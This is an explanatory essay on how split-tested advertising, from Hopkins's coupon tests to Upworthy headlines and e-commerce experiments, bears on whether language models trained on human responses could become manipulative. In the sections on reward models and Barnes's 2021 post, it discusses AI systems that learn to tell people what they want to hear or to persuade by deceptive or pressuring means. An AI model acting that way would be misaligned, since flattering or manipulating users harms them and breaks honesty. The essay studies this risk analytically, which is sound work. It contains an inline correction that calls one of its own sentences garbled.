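# Split-tested advertising as evidence about manipulation by language models

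## Split testing, and why it is cited in the argument about AI persuasion

A split test, or A/B test, is an experiment that shows different versions of a message to comparable groups of people and compares their responses. Mail-order advertisers ran early versions more than a century ago by placing two versions of an advertisement and counting the coupons each brought in. Companies now test headlines, buttons, emails and prices online in the same way, and Google and Microsoft each run more than 10,000 such tests a year.

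Some writers on the risks of AI take this record as evidence about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argue, roughly, that if advertisers can find words that sell by testing versions and counting responses, then a system that writes thousands of versions and learns from every response could find much better words, and for purposes other than selling. Critics answer that advertising, when researchers measure it properly, changes what people do very little. Both sides can cite experiments, but these mostly measure different quantities, and the difference is easiest to see in an example with small numbers.

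### What a split test measures

Random assignment makes the comparison fair. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes a typical online test, in which the company randomly assigns users to a group that gets the change or a group that does not, and collects data on both for a set period. Analysts then check whether the groups differ by more than chance would explain. Because assignment is random, the groups should match on average in age, income, prior interest in the product and everything else, which leaves the change as the only explanation for such a difference. Some advertisers instead alternate the versions from one reader to the next, which works nearly as well.

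In a hypothetical test, a soap maker prints the same advertisement, with a coupon for one bar, under two headlines. Headline A goes to 10,000 readers, who redeem 20 coupons, a response rate of 0.2%. Headline B goes to another 10,000, who redeem 40, a rate of 0.4%. Marketers call this kind of change lift, which can be relative or absolute. The relative lift of B over A is 100%, since B doubled the response. The absolute lift is 0.2 percentage points, or one extra coupon for every 500 readers, and 9,960 of B's 10,000 readers redeemed nothing.

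Counts this small are also noisy. If the two headlines were equally good, a gap of 20 coupons or more would still turn up in about one in a hundred such tests. The result is consistent with a true improvement of anywhere from about a sixth to more than threefold. The soap maker still has good reason to care about the difference, because among a million readers, headline B should bring in about 2,000 more coupons than headline A for the same printing bill.

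What nobody can tell from these counts is how many of the 40 would have bought the soap anyway. Gordon, Jerath and colleagues (2019), in *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, define the incremental effect of a campaign as the outcomes that would not have occurred without it. Measuring that takes a further group, a no-advertising group or holdout, whose members the experimenter picks at random and keeps from seeing the advertisement at all. Suppose the soap maker adds one, and the shops record every purchase:

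| Group (10,000 readers each) | Coupons redeemed | All bars sold |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | none | 100 |
| Headline A | 20 | 102 |
| Headline B | 40 | 105 |

Headline B still doubled the number of coupons, but it sold only five more bars than no advertisement did. The other 35 coupons gave a discount to people who were going to buy soap that week anyway. If no bars had sold without an advertisement and 40 had sold with headline B, the advertisement would have caused all 40 sales, but the coupon counts would have been the same.

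A gap between 100 and 105 sales could also easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the soap maker would need more than 600,000 readers in each group. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this problem by comparing the effect of price on consumers to a hammer and that of advertising to "a feather in a strong wind".

### Direct-response and brand advertising

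The soap coupon is direct-response advertising, which asks for an immediate action that someone can count. The Marketing Dictionary defines it by the message, which includes a means of reply, such as an address or telephone number, through which the audience can buy. Gordon and colleagues define it by the goal, an immediate result such as a purchase, store visit, registration, download or web page visit. Brand advertising aims to make people aware of a firm and like it, and there is no immediate action to count.

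The two overlap, because both are meant to lead to sales. Du, Joo and Wilbur (2018), in *Advertising and Brand Attitudes*, attribute the practical difference to time. An advertiser can credit a reaction within hours or days to the advertisement far more easily than a shift in opinion that builds over years. They also note in a footnote that practitioners use the same two labels for both an advertisement's content and its goal. This double usage accounts for a good part of the disagreement described below.

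Even direct-response advertisers often measure a step before the sale. The common example is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times an advertisement was shown. It is a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to count and stands in for what the advertiser wants. A headline can get more clicks than another but produce fewer sales, and one that produces more sales can still leave buyers regretting the purchase.

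### How a language model could learn from responses

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. After this initial training, developers adjust the model towards the behaviour they want, which is called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains in capability came mostly from making models bigger, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is used.

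The post-training method that matters most here is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people will like a text. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

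The reward model learns from pairs. Given a prompt x, an answer y that people preferred and an answer y′ that they did not, it assigns each answer a score r. The usual formula turns the gap between the scores into a predicted chance that people prefer y:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the model assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula doesn't include why people preferred y, which may have been because they found it true or because they found it flattering.

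A split test also yields a pair with a winner, so in principle its results could train a reward model too, though they are less suited to it than they seem. A paid rater reads both texts and picks one in minutes, whereas the soap maker needed 20,000 readers, nearly all of whom did nothing, to learn that one headline beat another. Clicks are more plentiful than coupons, which is a reason both to train on clicks and to worry about doing so. Lambert describes reward models themselves as proxies for the true objective. How hard a process searches for messages that score well, by trying more versions or by training longer on responses, is called optimization pressure. The stronger that pressure is, the more it matters whether the score tracks what anyone wanted.

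### Barnes's post and the quarrel underneath it

*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, gave an early and careful statement of the argument that persuasion suits this kind of training, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Barnes's central reason is that an attempt to persuade is short and its result is available at once, so a developer can collect an enormous number of graded examples. Advertisers already produce some through A/B tests. A developer could also pay people to chat with the system and report their opinions afterwards. Barnes calculates that at $20 an hour and six ten-minute chats an hour, $100 million buys 30 million conversations.

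Training a model to explain something correctly is harder than training it to persuade, because a developer can ask raters whether they were persuaded but needs an expert in the subject to check whether the explanation was right. Barnes concludes that developers could create persuasive systems unintentionally, because training on naive customer feedback rewards telling people what they want to hear.

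Barnes is far from confident in the post. Barnes grants that what people say right after a conversation is a poor guide to what they will believe or do next month. The measured effects of canvassing and propaganda looked small, and evolution presumably left humans with some resistance to manipulation by strangers. But Barnes also argues that personal attention is scarce. Friends and spouses probably influence people much more than any advertisement, and an AI companion could supply that sort of attention in bulk. Barnes gives only a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion will become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and calls such figures "very made-up".

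The post said there were no clear examples of easy and scalable ways to influence people. A reader objected in the comments that direct-response marketing has a robust evidence base showing that "certain types of arguments can scalably persuade people to buy things". A second reader answered that the robust evidence shows advertising has tiny effects, which less rigorous methods greatly overestimate. The first replied that those studies concerned brand advertising, while the effects of A/B tests on spam mail and online sales advertisements are immediately plain. As a counterexample, the second cited *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017), which analysed 432 experiments on Google's advertising network and counted purchases, sign-ups and similar actions. The first reader took this to be the only study on the list about direct response.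 The second had chosen it as the largest and most favourable study available, and asked three times for the literature on the other side. The thread ends with the first reader offering to recommend some books on the history of direct-response marketing.

The case for direct-response marketing is stronger than its defender made it. Someone who only wants to know which of two advertisements sells more does not need a holdout group that sees neither, because habitual buyers are equally common in both test groups and cancel out when sales are subtracted. A training process likewise needs only a comparison between texts, so it can improve for a long time without anyone learning how much the texts achieve compared with no text at all. Sales also measure what people do, which avoids Barnes's worry about professed opinions. Gains can also compound. Ten successive 10% improvements multiply the response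 by about 2.6, provided that every one is real and they do not overlap.

A sceptic can accept all of that. Even when headline A's response is multiplied by 2.6, more than 99 readers in 100 still ignore the advertisement. The marketers' record is also poor evidence of power over people. It seldom includes a group that saw no advertisement, so the advertisement gets credit for customers who would have bought anyway, and the people who wrote it up had every reason to remember the winners. Getting someone to buy soap a week early is very different from changing a conviction, and that difference seems to me to matter because Barnes was worried about beliefs.

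(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That last point carries weight, since Barnes's worry was about beliefs more than shopping.")

The Google experiments count as direct response if the label refers to the goal of the advertising, since Johnson and colleagues measured site visits and conversions. Nobody can tell whether they also count by content, because Google gave the researchers no information about the advertisements themselves. Without that information, the study cannot settle whether certain types of arguments sell better than others. It also compares advertising with no advertising, while the first reader's claim was about one message against another.

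Johnson and colleagues call the effects "tiny" relative to the variation in marketing outcomes, which makes them hard to detect. Yet they report a median relative lift of 8% in conversions and very strong statistical evidence that the advertisements changed behaviour. So the two readers could both be largely right, because wording may change the response rate a good deal while the rate stays very low.

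### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Neither reader asked whether the winning advertisements were honest, and they could not have learned this from counting coupons. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, and the word implies no wrongdoing. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that research on AI already uses the word in this broad way. Deception means causing a false belief, whether by a false statement, a misleading impression or an omission. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving reasons, though scholars dispute the exact definition.

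Suppose headline B reads "Half price until Saturday". The headline gives readers a reason to hurry if the offer ends on Saturday, but deceives them if the soap maker plans to renew it every week. In a third case, the deadline is real, but the soap maker set it only because hurried people compare fewer prices. Some would call this manipulation even though every word is true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* gives the selective use of facts as another case with no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. The headline might bring in 40 coupons in all three cases, and a reward model trained on coupons would give it the same score each time.

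To support a conclusion about language models, evidence from advertising must therefore show how large the effects are, compared with both no message and a rival message. It must also show which techniques keep gaining as optimization pressure rises and which stop after the first few tries. Finally, it must show at what point a message that wins by these methods stops persuading people and starts manipulating them.

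## What mail-order and newspaper tests recorded

Mail-order firms used keyed coupons to tell which advertisement had produced each reply. They printed a small code, the key, in each coupon or return address, such as "Dept. 14" for an advertisement in the March issue of a magazine and "Dept. 15" for a different one in April. Readers filled in their name and address and posted the coupon. Clerks sorted the post by key, counted the replies and later the orders, and divided the price of the advertising space by each count to get a cost per reply and a cost per order for every advertisement. Makers of goods sold in shops could do much the same with a coupon for a sample or a booklet.

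The key identifies the advertisement but doesn't make the comparison fair. April's advertisement may have had a better page, or a better month for selling. Newspapers later offered split runs, in which the printer alternated two versions of the same page from copy to copy, each with its own key. Every newsstand and street then received both versions on the same day in nearly equal numbers. The version a reader got didn't depend on anything about the reader, so a split run comes close to random assignment, unlike keyed coupons in different issues or magazines.

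### Hopkins's figures

Claude Hopkins, a copywriter who became president of the agency Lord & Thomas, wrote the classic account of coupon testing, *Scientific Advertising* (1923). In it, he said that advertising had "reached the status of a science", with laws that agencies had established by comparing thousands of traced advertisements. In his autobiography, *My Life in Advertising*, he put the number of coupons he had sent out at "hundreds of millions".

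Hopkins's most striking example is an article that sold for five dollars. The firm's advertisement brought in replies at 85 cents each. A second man wrote one that he thought better, and its replies cost $14.20 each. A third man's advertisement ran for two years at an average of 41 cents. At the 250,000 replies a year that Hopkins gives, going from 85 cents to 41 saved about $110,000 annually. He then describes advertisers who don't trace their returns as "paying for sales from 2 to 35 times what they need cost". But the figures are for replies rather than sales, and he warns in his first chapter that some advertisements bring in worthless replies and that an advertiser should judge by the cost per customer.

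Hopkins had more data on headlines than on anything else. He kept keyed returns for nearly two thousand headlines on one product, all printed above nearly identical text, and he calls it "not uncommon" for a new headline to multiply the returns by five or ten. Other ratios in the book are guesses. A headline about a car's sporty body "might" beat one about its universal joint by fifty to one, and a claim that a soap cures eczema "may" interest one reader in a hundred, while a claim about complexion would interest nearly all.

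The soap example suggests that these large ratios reflect how many readers already wanted what each headline offered. Hopkins wrote that a headline's purpose is to "pick out people you can interest". If ten times as many people want a better complexion as want a cure for eczema, the complexion headline can bring ten times the coupons without changing what any reader wants. When advertisers did try to change people, the traced results were poor. Hopkins reports tests in which persuading someone to take up tooth brushing cost $20 to $25, far more than the customer would ever repay, and a campaign to get people to eat oatmeal whose results were "too small to discover". He advised selling toothpaste to people who already brushed rather than trying to create the habit, although popular histories credit his work for Pepsodent toothpaste with spreading it.

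Hopkins's evidence on specific claims is weaker because it compares sales before and after a change, so other events in the same period could explain the results. A clothing firm replaced "Lowest prices in America" with "Our net profit is 3 per cent", and by his account its sales rose sensationally the next year. A razor maker advertised a 78-second shave and did equally well. Schlitz, a brewer, described its filtered air, its bottles washed four times and the 1,018 experiments behind its yeast, and had what he calls the greatest success in the history of beer advertising. He argues that readers discount a boast but accept a figure, because "People do not expect an advertiser to lie." He also admits that any brewer could have made the same claims, since the methods were ordinary. Every statement about the beer could therefore be true and still give drinkers the false impression that rival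 beers were less pure.

Free samples produced the biggest counts. A single issue of the New York papers brought 1,460,000 requests for a can of evaporated milk. For another product, each request cost 70 cents by post, but 18 to 22 cents when the same advertisements let readers hand in the coupon at a local store. Charging ten cents for a sample could add between 40 cents and a dollar to the cost of each reply. These large differences are plausible, but they mostly show that people prefer things to be free and close by. In another case, two makers sold nearly identical foods. One gave away packages. The other had customers take a coupon to a store, and paid the store the full retail price. The package was free to the customer either way, yet according to Hopkins the first maker failed and the second succeeded, because giving the product away made it seem less valuable. The two companies may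 have differed in many other ways.

Hopkins makes similar claims for guarantees and terms. "Pay in a week if you like them" proved "many times as impressive" as a promise to refund money already paid. One firm made a fortune by having the local dealer sign the guarantee instead of a distant manufacturer. A maker of sewing-machine motors offered a week's free trial and sold to about nine in ten of those who tried one, though only interested households would have asked. A free trial protects the buyer, which is a good reason to accept the offer. Other successful offers gave buyers much less reason to accept. Some unprofitable advertisements for a set of business books began to sell them in the hundreds of thousands once the seller offered to print the buyer's name in gilt on each volume. Hopkins attributes this to a "peculiar kink in human psychology". He also noticed that many successful letters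 put an expiry date on the offer to "overcome the tendency to delay".

### Caples and the advertisement that sold 19½ times as much

John Caples came to copywriting a generation later. In 1926 he wrote one of the most famous mail-order advertisements, for a correspondence course in music, with a headline that began "They Laughed When I Sat Down at the Piano". His manual *Tested Advertising Methods* appeared in 1932 and reached a fifth edition in 1998. Caples ranked headlines that appealed to the reader's self-interest first and those that offered news second, and he warned against headlines that aroused only curiosity. Hopkins had called curiosity one of the strongest human incentives, but he too distrusted clever headlines that attracted the wrong people.

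The manual also contains a figure that marketers still repeat, usually without the details. Caples wrote that he had seen one mail-order advertisement sell 19½ times as much as another. Both ran in the same publication, took up the same amount of space, and had photographs and carefully written text. He attributed the difference to the appeal, meaning the benefit the advertisement offered the reader. The figure compares two messages by sales, which makes it better evidence than a ratio of replies or clicks, but it doesn't show how many people would have bought with no advertisement at all.

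The passage, as marketers usually quote it, does not identify the product or either appeal, and it gives no number of orders. The ratio of 19½ could come from 39 orders against two, and counts that small are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about five to well over a hundred. "The same publication" need not mean the same issue, so the test may not have been a split run. Caples also picked out this gap as memorable after a working life spent comparing advertisements, so it is weak evidence about the typical gap.

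A huge ratio can also result from a very bad losing advertisement. In Hopkins's example of the five-dollar article, the best advertisement beat the worst by nearly 35 to one, but it beat the one the firm was already running by only about two to one. The second ratio is the useful one for judging what testing can add to competent writing.

### How far to trust the record

Both men made their living from advertising, and *Scientific Advertising* is partly an advertisement itself. In the chapter on test campaigns, Hopkins tells manufacturers that a trial in four or five towns, for $3,000 to $5,000, will show them what national advertising would bring. The book includes losing advertisements chiefly to make a winner look better. Hopkins says that a copywriter's judgement errs "often nine times in ten", which implies many failures that he does not describe. He rarely names the firm or gives the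 number of replies, and he never gives a margin of error. He reports that when an incubator seller enlarged his advertisement by 50% to fit in a row of chickens, his cost per reply rose by "exactly that 50 per cent". This is suspicious, because the two advertisements would have to have drawn the same number of replies.

Picking winners from noisy counts exaggerates how good they are. Hopkins describes a magazine publisher who tried as many as twenty-five letters on a thousand people each before sending the best one to five million. Suppose all twenty-five were equally good and 2% of people would answer any of them. Each letter should get about 20 replies, but the best would typically get about 29 and the worst about 12 by luck alone. A writer who published only those two results could report that one letter got more than twice as many replies as another, even though the letters were equally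 good.

The lack of a no-advertising group is a separate fault, and a larger sample would not fix it. Hopkins came close to supplying such a group, but he does not report a town that got no advertising of any kind. He advised advertisers to give samples in some towns and none in others, do the same with window displays, and then compare total sales. He reports that the display tests often found no effect. A display could bring one store most of the trade without increasing the maker's total sales.

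He also tells of a man who spent up to $700,000 a year on advertising and sometimes thought his business would be just as large without it. Hopkins replied that the advertising was certainly worthless, and that he could prove it within a week by offering five dollars to anyone who wrote in to say they had read an advertisement through. That offer would have measured how many people read the advertisements, but the man wondered whether they increased sales, which he could have found out by stopping the advertising in a few towns. The lack of a comparison without advertising matters less in the pure mail-order tests, because few people would have ordered an incubator from a distant firm they had never seen advertised, though some buyers would have found the firm through its catalogue or a friend.

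The evidence that survives these objections is the behaviour of firms that had to pay for their own mistakes. The publisher who posted five million copies of a letter kept counting the replies, so if the letter had won its test by luck, its response rate would have fallen in the mass mailing, at the publisher's expense. A lucky week can't explain an advertisement that averages 41 cents a reply for two years. Firms repeatedly staked money on such differences, which is good evidence that the wording and the offer changed how many people responded. Modern collections of online tests are a better guide to the size of the usual difference, because they include many losers.

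Two cases also give conflicting hints about whether testing keeps producing improvements over a long time. Hopkins and his colleagues tried more than fifty selling plans for one food advertiser in five years. They found occasional small improvements, and then a plan that cut the cost of selling by 75% compared with the previous best. Mead, who sold bicycles by post, compared advertisements for many years and then stopped. He told Hopkins that he would not change a single word for $10,000, evidently because he believed there was little left to gain.

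### Liquozone

Before Hopkins wrote about the laws of advertising, he helped run a company that sold a fraudulent medicine called Liquozone. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams, who was no relation, exposed it in a series for *Collier's Weekly*. *The Great American Fraud* (Adams, 1905) described Liquozone as nearly 99% water, with about 0.9% sulphuric acid and a smaller amount of sulphurous acid. The company had sold it as liquid oxygen that killed germs inside the body, and recommended it for a long list of diseases.

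The advertising had many of the qualities that Hopkins later praised, including specific detail and a person behind the product. One pamphlet told how Professor Pauli, a great German chemist, had worked for twenty years in poverty and ridicule to liquefy oxygen. Adams traced Pauli to a Mr Powley of Toronto, formerly in the piano business. The company also claimed the support of an "overwhelming number of medical authorities". One of its documents bore the name of a Chicago hospital but came from a young doctor there, whom the company had paid $25 for laboratory tests. The doctor had told the company's agent that the mixture would be worthless as a medicine. In another doctor's letter, someone had struck out in blue pencil a passage saying that Liquozone had not worked for him. The company listed Hull House, a Chicago charity, as a constant user, but Hull House had never used the product and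 had protested at the claim.

Adams limited the blame he gave Hopkins, because the general scheme and most of the bogus or distorted medical letters dated from before Hopkins arrived. But Hopkins and the company's president, Douglas Smith, ran the business during the enormous advertising campaign that followed.

*Collier's* then arranged experiments on Liquozone with an untreated group, which nobody had done for the advertising. A New York laboratory infected 24 guinea pigs with anthrax and let the company's representative choose twelve of them to receive Liquozone. All 24 died within a day. In a diphtheria test, all six treated animals died, while two of three untreated ones lived. These numbers are too small to prove Adams's further charge that Liquozone made infections worse, but the results would be very unlikely if it cured these diseases. The company's representative agreed that the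 tests were fair and that the product had failed as an internal germicide.

Sales could not have revealed this. A reader who believed in Professor Pauli sent the same money as one who had read an honest description, so a firm that judged its advertisements by the orders they brought, as Hopkins taught, would have had no reason to drop him. Repeat purchases would have helped little, because many people who take a tonic for an upset stomach recover within days whatever they drink, and they may well credit the bottle. An advertiser makes the same mistake when he credits a coupon for soap that the customer was going to buy anyway. The case shows that a false claim can pass a sales test as long as buyers cannot check it, but Adams gives no figures for replies, so we cannot tell whether the lies sold better than the truth would have.

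Bad publicity and the threat of bans eventually forced a change in Liquozone's advertising. North Dakota had forbidden the product's sale, and the lawyers on the company's board, who had joined without looking into its advertising, began to censor the copy. They removed the testimonials and the references to Professor Pauli and liquid oxygen. Adams found no definite, intentional misstatement in the new material. It carried the line "I'm well because of Liquozone" in huge type, above a list of the diseases "where it applies" that was longer than the old one.

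## Large collections of online split tests: which techniques win, and by how much

Online companies can keep the results of every version they test, including the losers, and some have published these results or let researchers count them. In these collections, the usual difference between two messages is far smaller than the differences Hopkins and Caples reported. A few very large differences have also held up, and what heavier optimization could achieve depends greatly on how often they occur.

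### Headlines at Upworthy

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, repackaged videos and stories that its staff thought deserved a bigger audience. *When curiosity gaps backfire* reports that an early success, a video captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", drew 17 million views after the founders renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015, with 150,817 versions shown about 538 million times. For each article, editors created several versions, called "packages", each with a headline and an image. The website picked one at random for each browser session and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story and tested only the most promising, so even the losing headlines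 had been preselected. No test included a deliberately plain headline as a baseline.

In the Upworthy tests, the average version was shown about 3,600 times and got about 54 clicks. Chance alone typically moves a count of 54 by about 14%, so if five versions were equally good, the one with the most clicks would typically get over a third more than the one with the fewest. A single test is therefore weak evidence, but thousands of them together can reveal small effects.

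Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used 12,448 of the tests to study whether negative words attract clicks. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines written for the same story. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word went with a 2.3% relative increase in the click-through rate, and each extra positive word with a 1.0% relative decrease. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word corresponds to roughly one extra click per 3,100 showings. Sad words raised the click-through rate slightly, and angry words had no clear effect. Fearful words lowered it slightly, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

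The website assigned headlines at random, but not the negative words within them, so a headline with "awful" in it may also be more specific than its rivals or give away more of the story. Adjusting statistically for length and complexity removes only part of that problem. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, rechecked the negative-word result by having language models judge the tone of each headline instead of counting words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer. Combinations of features may do better than single ones. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, another analysis of the archive, found that headlines that were negative and also mentioned a group identity had a click rate 9.9% higher, apparently relative to headlines with neither.

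Whole headlines differed far more than this. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reproduce, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by the boss drew clicks from 0.92% of viewers. Another headline for the same story, which asked for 12 minutes in support of the troops, drew 0.21%, but it gave readers little hint of what the story was about. In the other three tests they reproduce, the best headline beat the worst by about 60%, though some of that difference would be luck. Single words explain little of this variation, so wording rules would probably capture much less of the available gain than a system that could judge whole headlines.

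Click rates also fell over time. In the same analysis, a one-standard-deviation increase in the site's age was associated with about 27% lower odds of a click, while a one-standard-deviation increase in negative words raised the odds by 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. The audience and the page layout also changed over the same period, so the decline is only weak evidence that a winning technique becomes less effective over time.

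Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Author Correction* that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22%, were probably not properly randomized. Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, the latter a co-author of the Google advertising study that the LessWrong readers argued over, had noticed that the versions in some tests had been shown suspiciously unequal numbers of times. The likely cause was a cache, a store of ready-made pages for handling heavy traffic, which served one version to everybody until it expired and then served the next. The headline a visitor saw may therefore have depended on the time of day. Matias (2024) reports that the research teams re-ran their analyses without the suspect tests and that no finding changed materially.

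### Scarcity, urgency and the colour of buttons

Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017), in *What Works in E-commerce*, measured revenue per visitor rather than clicks on headlines, using 6,700 tests that retailers and travel companies had run on software from a firm called Qubit. According to a summary by the Korean site PPSS, they sorted about 2,600 of the tests into 29 techniques. For each technique listed, the table gives the average relative change in revenue per visitor compared with the same website without it, as reported by PPSS and VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017).

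| Technique | Average relative change in revenue per visitor |
|---|---|
| Scarcity ("only two left") | +2.9% |
| Social proof ("popular today") | +2.3% |
| Urgency (a deadline or countdown) | +1.5% |
| Winning back visitors who leave | +1.1% |
| Product recommendations | +0.4% |
| Page redesign | +0.2% |
| Colour | 0.0% |
| Buttons | −0.2% |
| Navigation | −0.2% |
| Wording on buttons | −0.3% |

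Only the top four techniques raised revenue per visitor by 1% or more, and more than 90% of all the tests changed revenue by no more than about 1.2% in either direction. A shop that adopted all four would earn about 8% more per visitor if their effects didn't overlap, but they probably do overlap. Hopkins had noticed successful letters using an expiry date to keep readers from delaying. This technique raised revenue by an average of 1.5% across many shops, including the tests where it failed.

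Qubit sold software for personalizing websites, so it had a business interest in the report's message that psychological and personalized techniques beat cosmetic ones, though it did have the accounting firm PwC check the data and method. A more basic limit is that shops chose where to try each technique. A scarcity notice suits a hotel site with few rooms left, and its average effect may not carry over to a shop with plenty of stock. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices* supports this caution. Across its 2,732 tests at 252 firms, price promotions worked best early in a visit and shipping offers worked best near the checkout.

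The three strongest techniques pressure buyers as well as inform them. A notice that two rooms are left may be true or invented, like the soap maker's Saturday deadline, and invented notices are the kind of deceptive design that regulators have pursued. Qubit's averages include all the notices its customers used, whether true or false.

### How often tested ideas succeed

Large technology firms have published the share of their tested ideas that were real improvements. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected these rates and calculated how often an apparent win would be a false alarm. The false alarm rate depends on a test's power, the chance that it detects a real improvement of the size the firm cares about. The usual target is 80%.

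| Company | Ideas that succeed | Wins that are false, at 80% power | Wins that are false, at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Of 1,000 ideas tested at a firm like Netflix, about 100 are real improvements, and tests with 80% power detect 80 of them. The other 900 do nothing useful, but at the usual significance threshold 2.5% of them, about 22, will appear to win by chance. So roughly 22 of the 102 apparent winners are false. Tests with less power detect fewer real improvements but produce just as many false winners.

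Most ideas tested online fail, even though paid professionals usually thought them good enough to build. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that at Microsoft as a whole, a third of ideas help, a third make no difference and a third do harm. The successes are also small. At Airbnb, 250 tests of search results over a year and a half improved bookings by a combined 6%. About 8% of those tests succeeded, which means roughly 20 winners with an average gain of 0.3% each.

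Firms that run tests with less discipline will report more wins, because stopping a test at a lucky moment makes noise look like a real effect. The Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2020) summarizes an analysis of 2,101 commercial tests on the Optimizely platform, in which about 57% of experimenters stopped early once a result reached 90% confidence. Upworthy's editors also watched running totals and ended tests when they were satisfied.

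A published result about rounded buttons shows how large the exaggeration can be. Biswas, Abell and Chacko (2023) reported that changing a website's square elements to rounded ones raised the click-through rate from 7.2% to 11.2%, a relative lift of 55%. The test had 919 visits, with about 53 clicks for the rounded version and 32 for the square one. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison on three large websites with more than 7.1 million users. The combined relative lift was 0.21%, too small to distinguish from zero even with that many people. In their experience of thousands of tests, relative lifts are typically under 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%.

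Outside commerce, too, average effects were smaller in a complete set of trials than in published ones. *RCTs to Scale* (Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, 2022) compared nudges in academic journals with every trial run by two large American nudge units that work with government agencies, a total of 126 trials on 23 million people. Nudges are changes in wording or presentation that leave people's options and payoffs alone, such as a reminder or a clearer letter. The journal nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a 33% increase over the control groups. The nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, or 8%.

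DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of this gap, and that most of the rest comes from published trials having tested different kinds of nudge. When a trial has few participants, only a very large measured effect counts as statistically significant. Journals prefer significant results, so the small trials they publish tend to be those in which chance inflated the effect. An 8% relative lift from rewording a letter is still useful to a tax office, and it is larger than most of the website effects above, perhaps because official letters had been refined less than shopping pages.

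### The gain from choosing the best of n versions

A language model can write a thousand versions of a message as easily as ten. The value of the extra 990 depends on how much the versions differ and how well a test can detect those differences. A short derivation gives the exact relationship.

Suppose that the true effects of the versions, measured relative to the average version, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation t. A test adds a random measurement error with standard deviation s. The measured effects then have standard deviation √(t² + s²). Let m(n) be the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. On average, the winner's measured effect is

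√(t² + s²) × m(n)

Part of this is luck. For any version, the best estimate of the true effect is the measured effect multiplied by t²/(t² + s²), the share of the measured variation that is real. Multiplying the two expressions gives the expected true gain from choosing the winner:

gain = t² / √(t² + s²) × m(n)

Suppose the true differences between versions and the sampling noise both have a standard deviation of 5% (t and s). The winner of 100 versions will then appear to beat the average by about 17.7%, and half of that gain is real. The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, m(n), is about 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. This makes the winner's true gain about 5.4% with 10 versions, 8.9% with 100 and 11.5% with 1,000, so each tenfold increase in versions adds less than the one before. These gains are relative to the average version, so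 the winner of 1,000 would raise a response rate of 0.2% to about 0.22%.

Keeping the error at 5% is expensive. It takes about 400 clicks per version, which at Upworthy's overall click rate means roughly 26,000 showings. A thousand versions would need 26 million. If the audience is fixed instead, extra versions spread it thinner:

| Versions | True gain with 26,000 showings per version | True gain with 260,000 showings in total |
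|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 1.6% |

The last figure is rough, since each version would get only about four clicks, and an experimenter could do better by dropping weak versions early. Still, when responses are scarce, writing more versions can make the final choice worse, so the ability to write many versions doesn't help much by itself. It would help more if a reward model could accurately predict responses without showing every version to an audience, or if the versions differed more from one another. Going from 100 versions to 200 raises the gain from 8.9% to 9.7%, while doubling t to 10%, with 100 versions, raises it to 22%.

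Repeated rounds of testing could also gain more than one big round. A single test of 50 versions gains about 8%. Five rounds of ten, each starting from the last winner, would gain about 30% in total if the new versions always varied as much as the old. That assumption is doubtful, because a message that has already won several rounds may leave less to improve. Kohavi and Thomke report that dozens of changes a month together raised Bing's revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. But those changes covered a whole advertising business, and nobody has shown that the wording of one message can keep improving at such a rate.

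### Rare, very large effects

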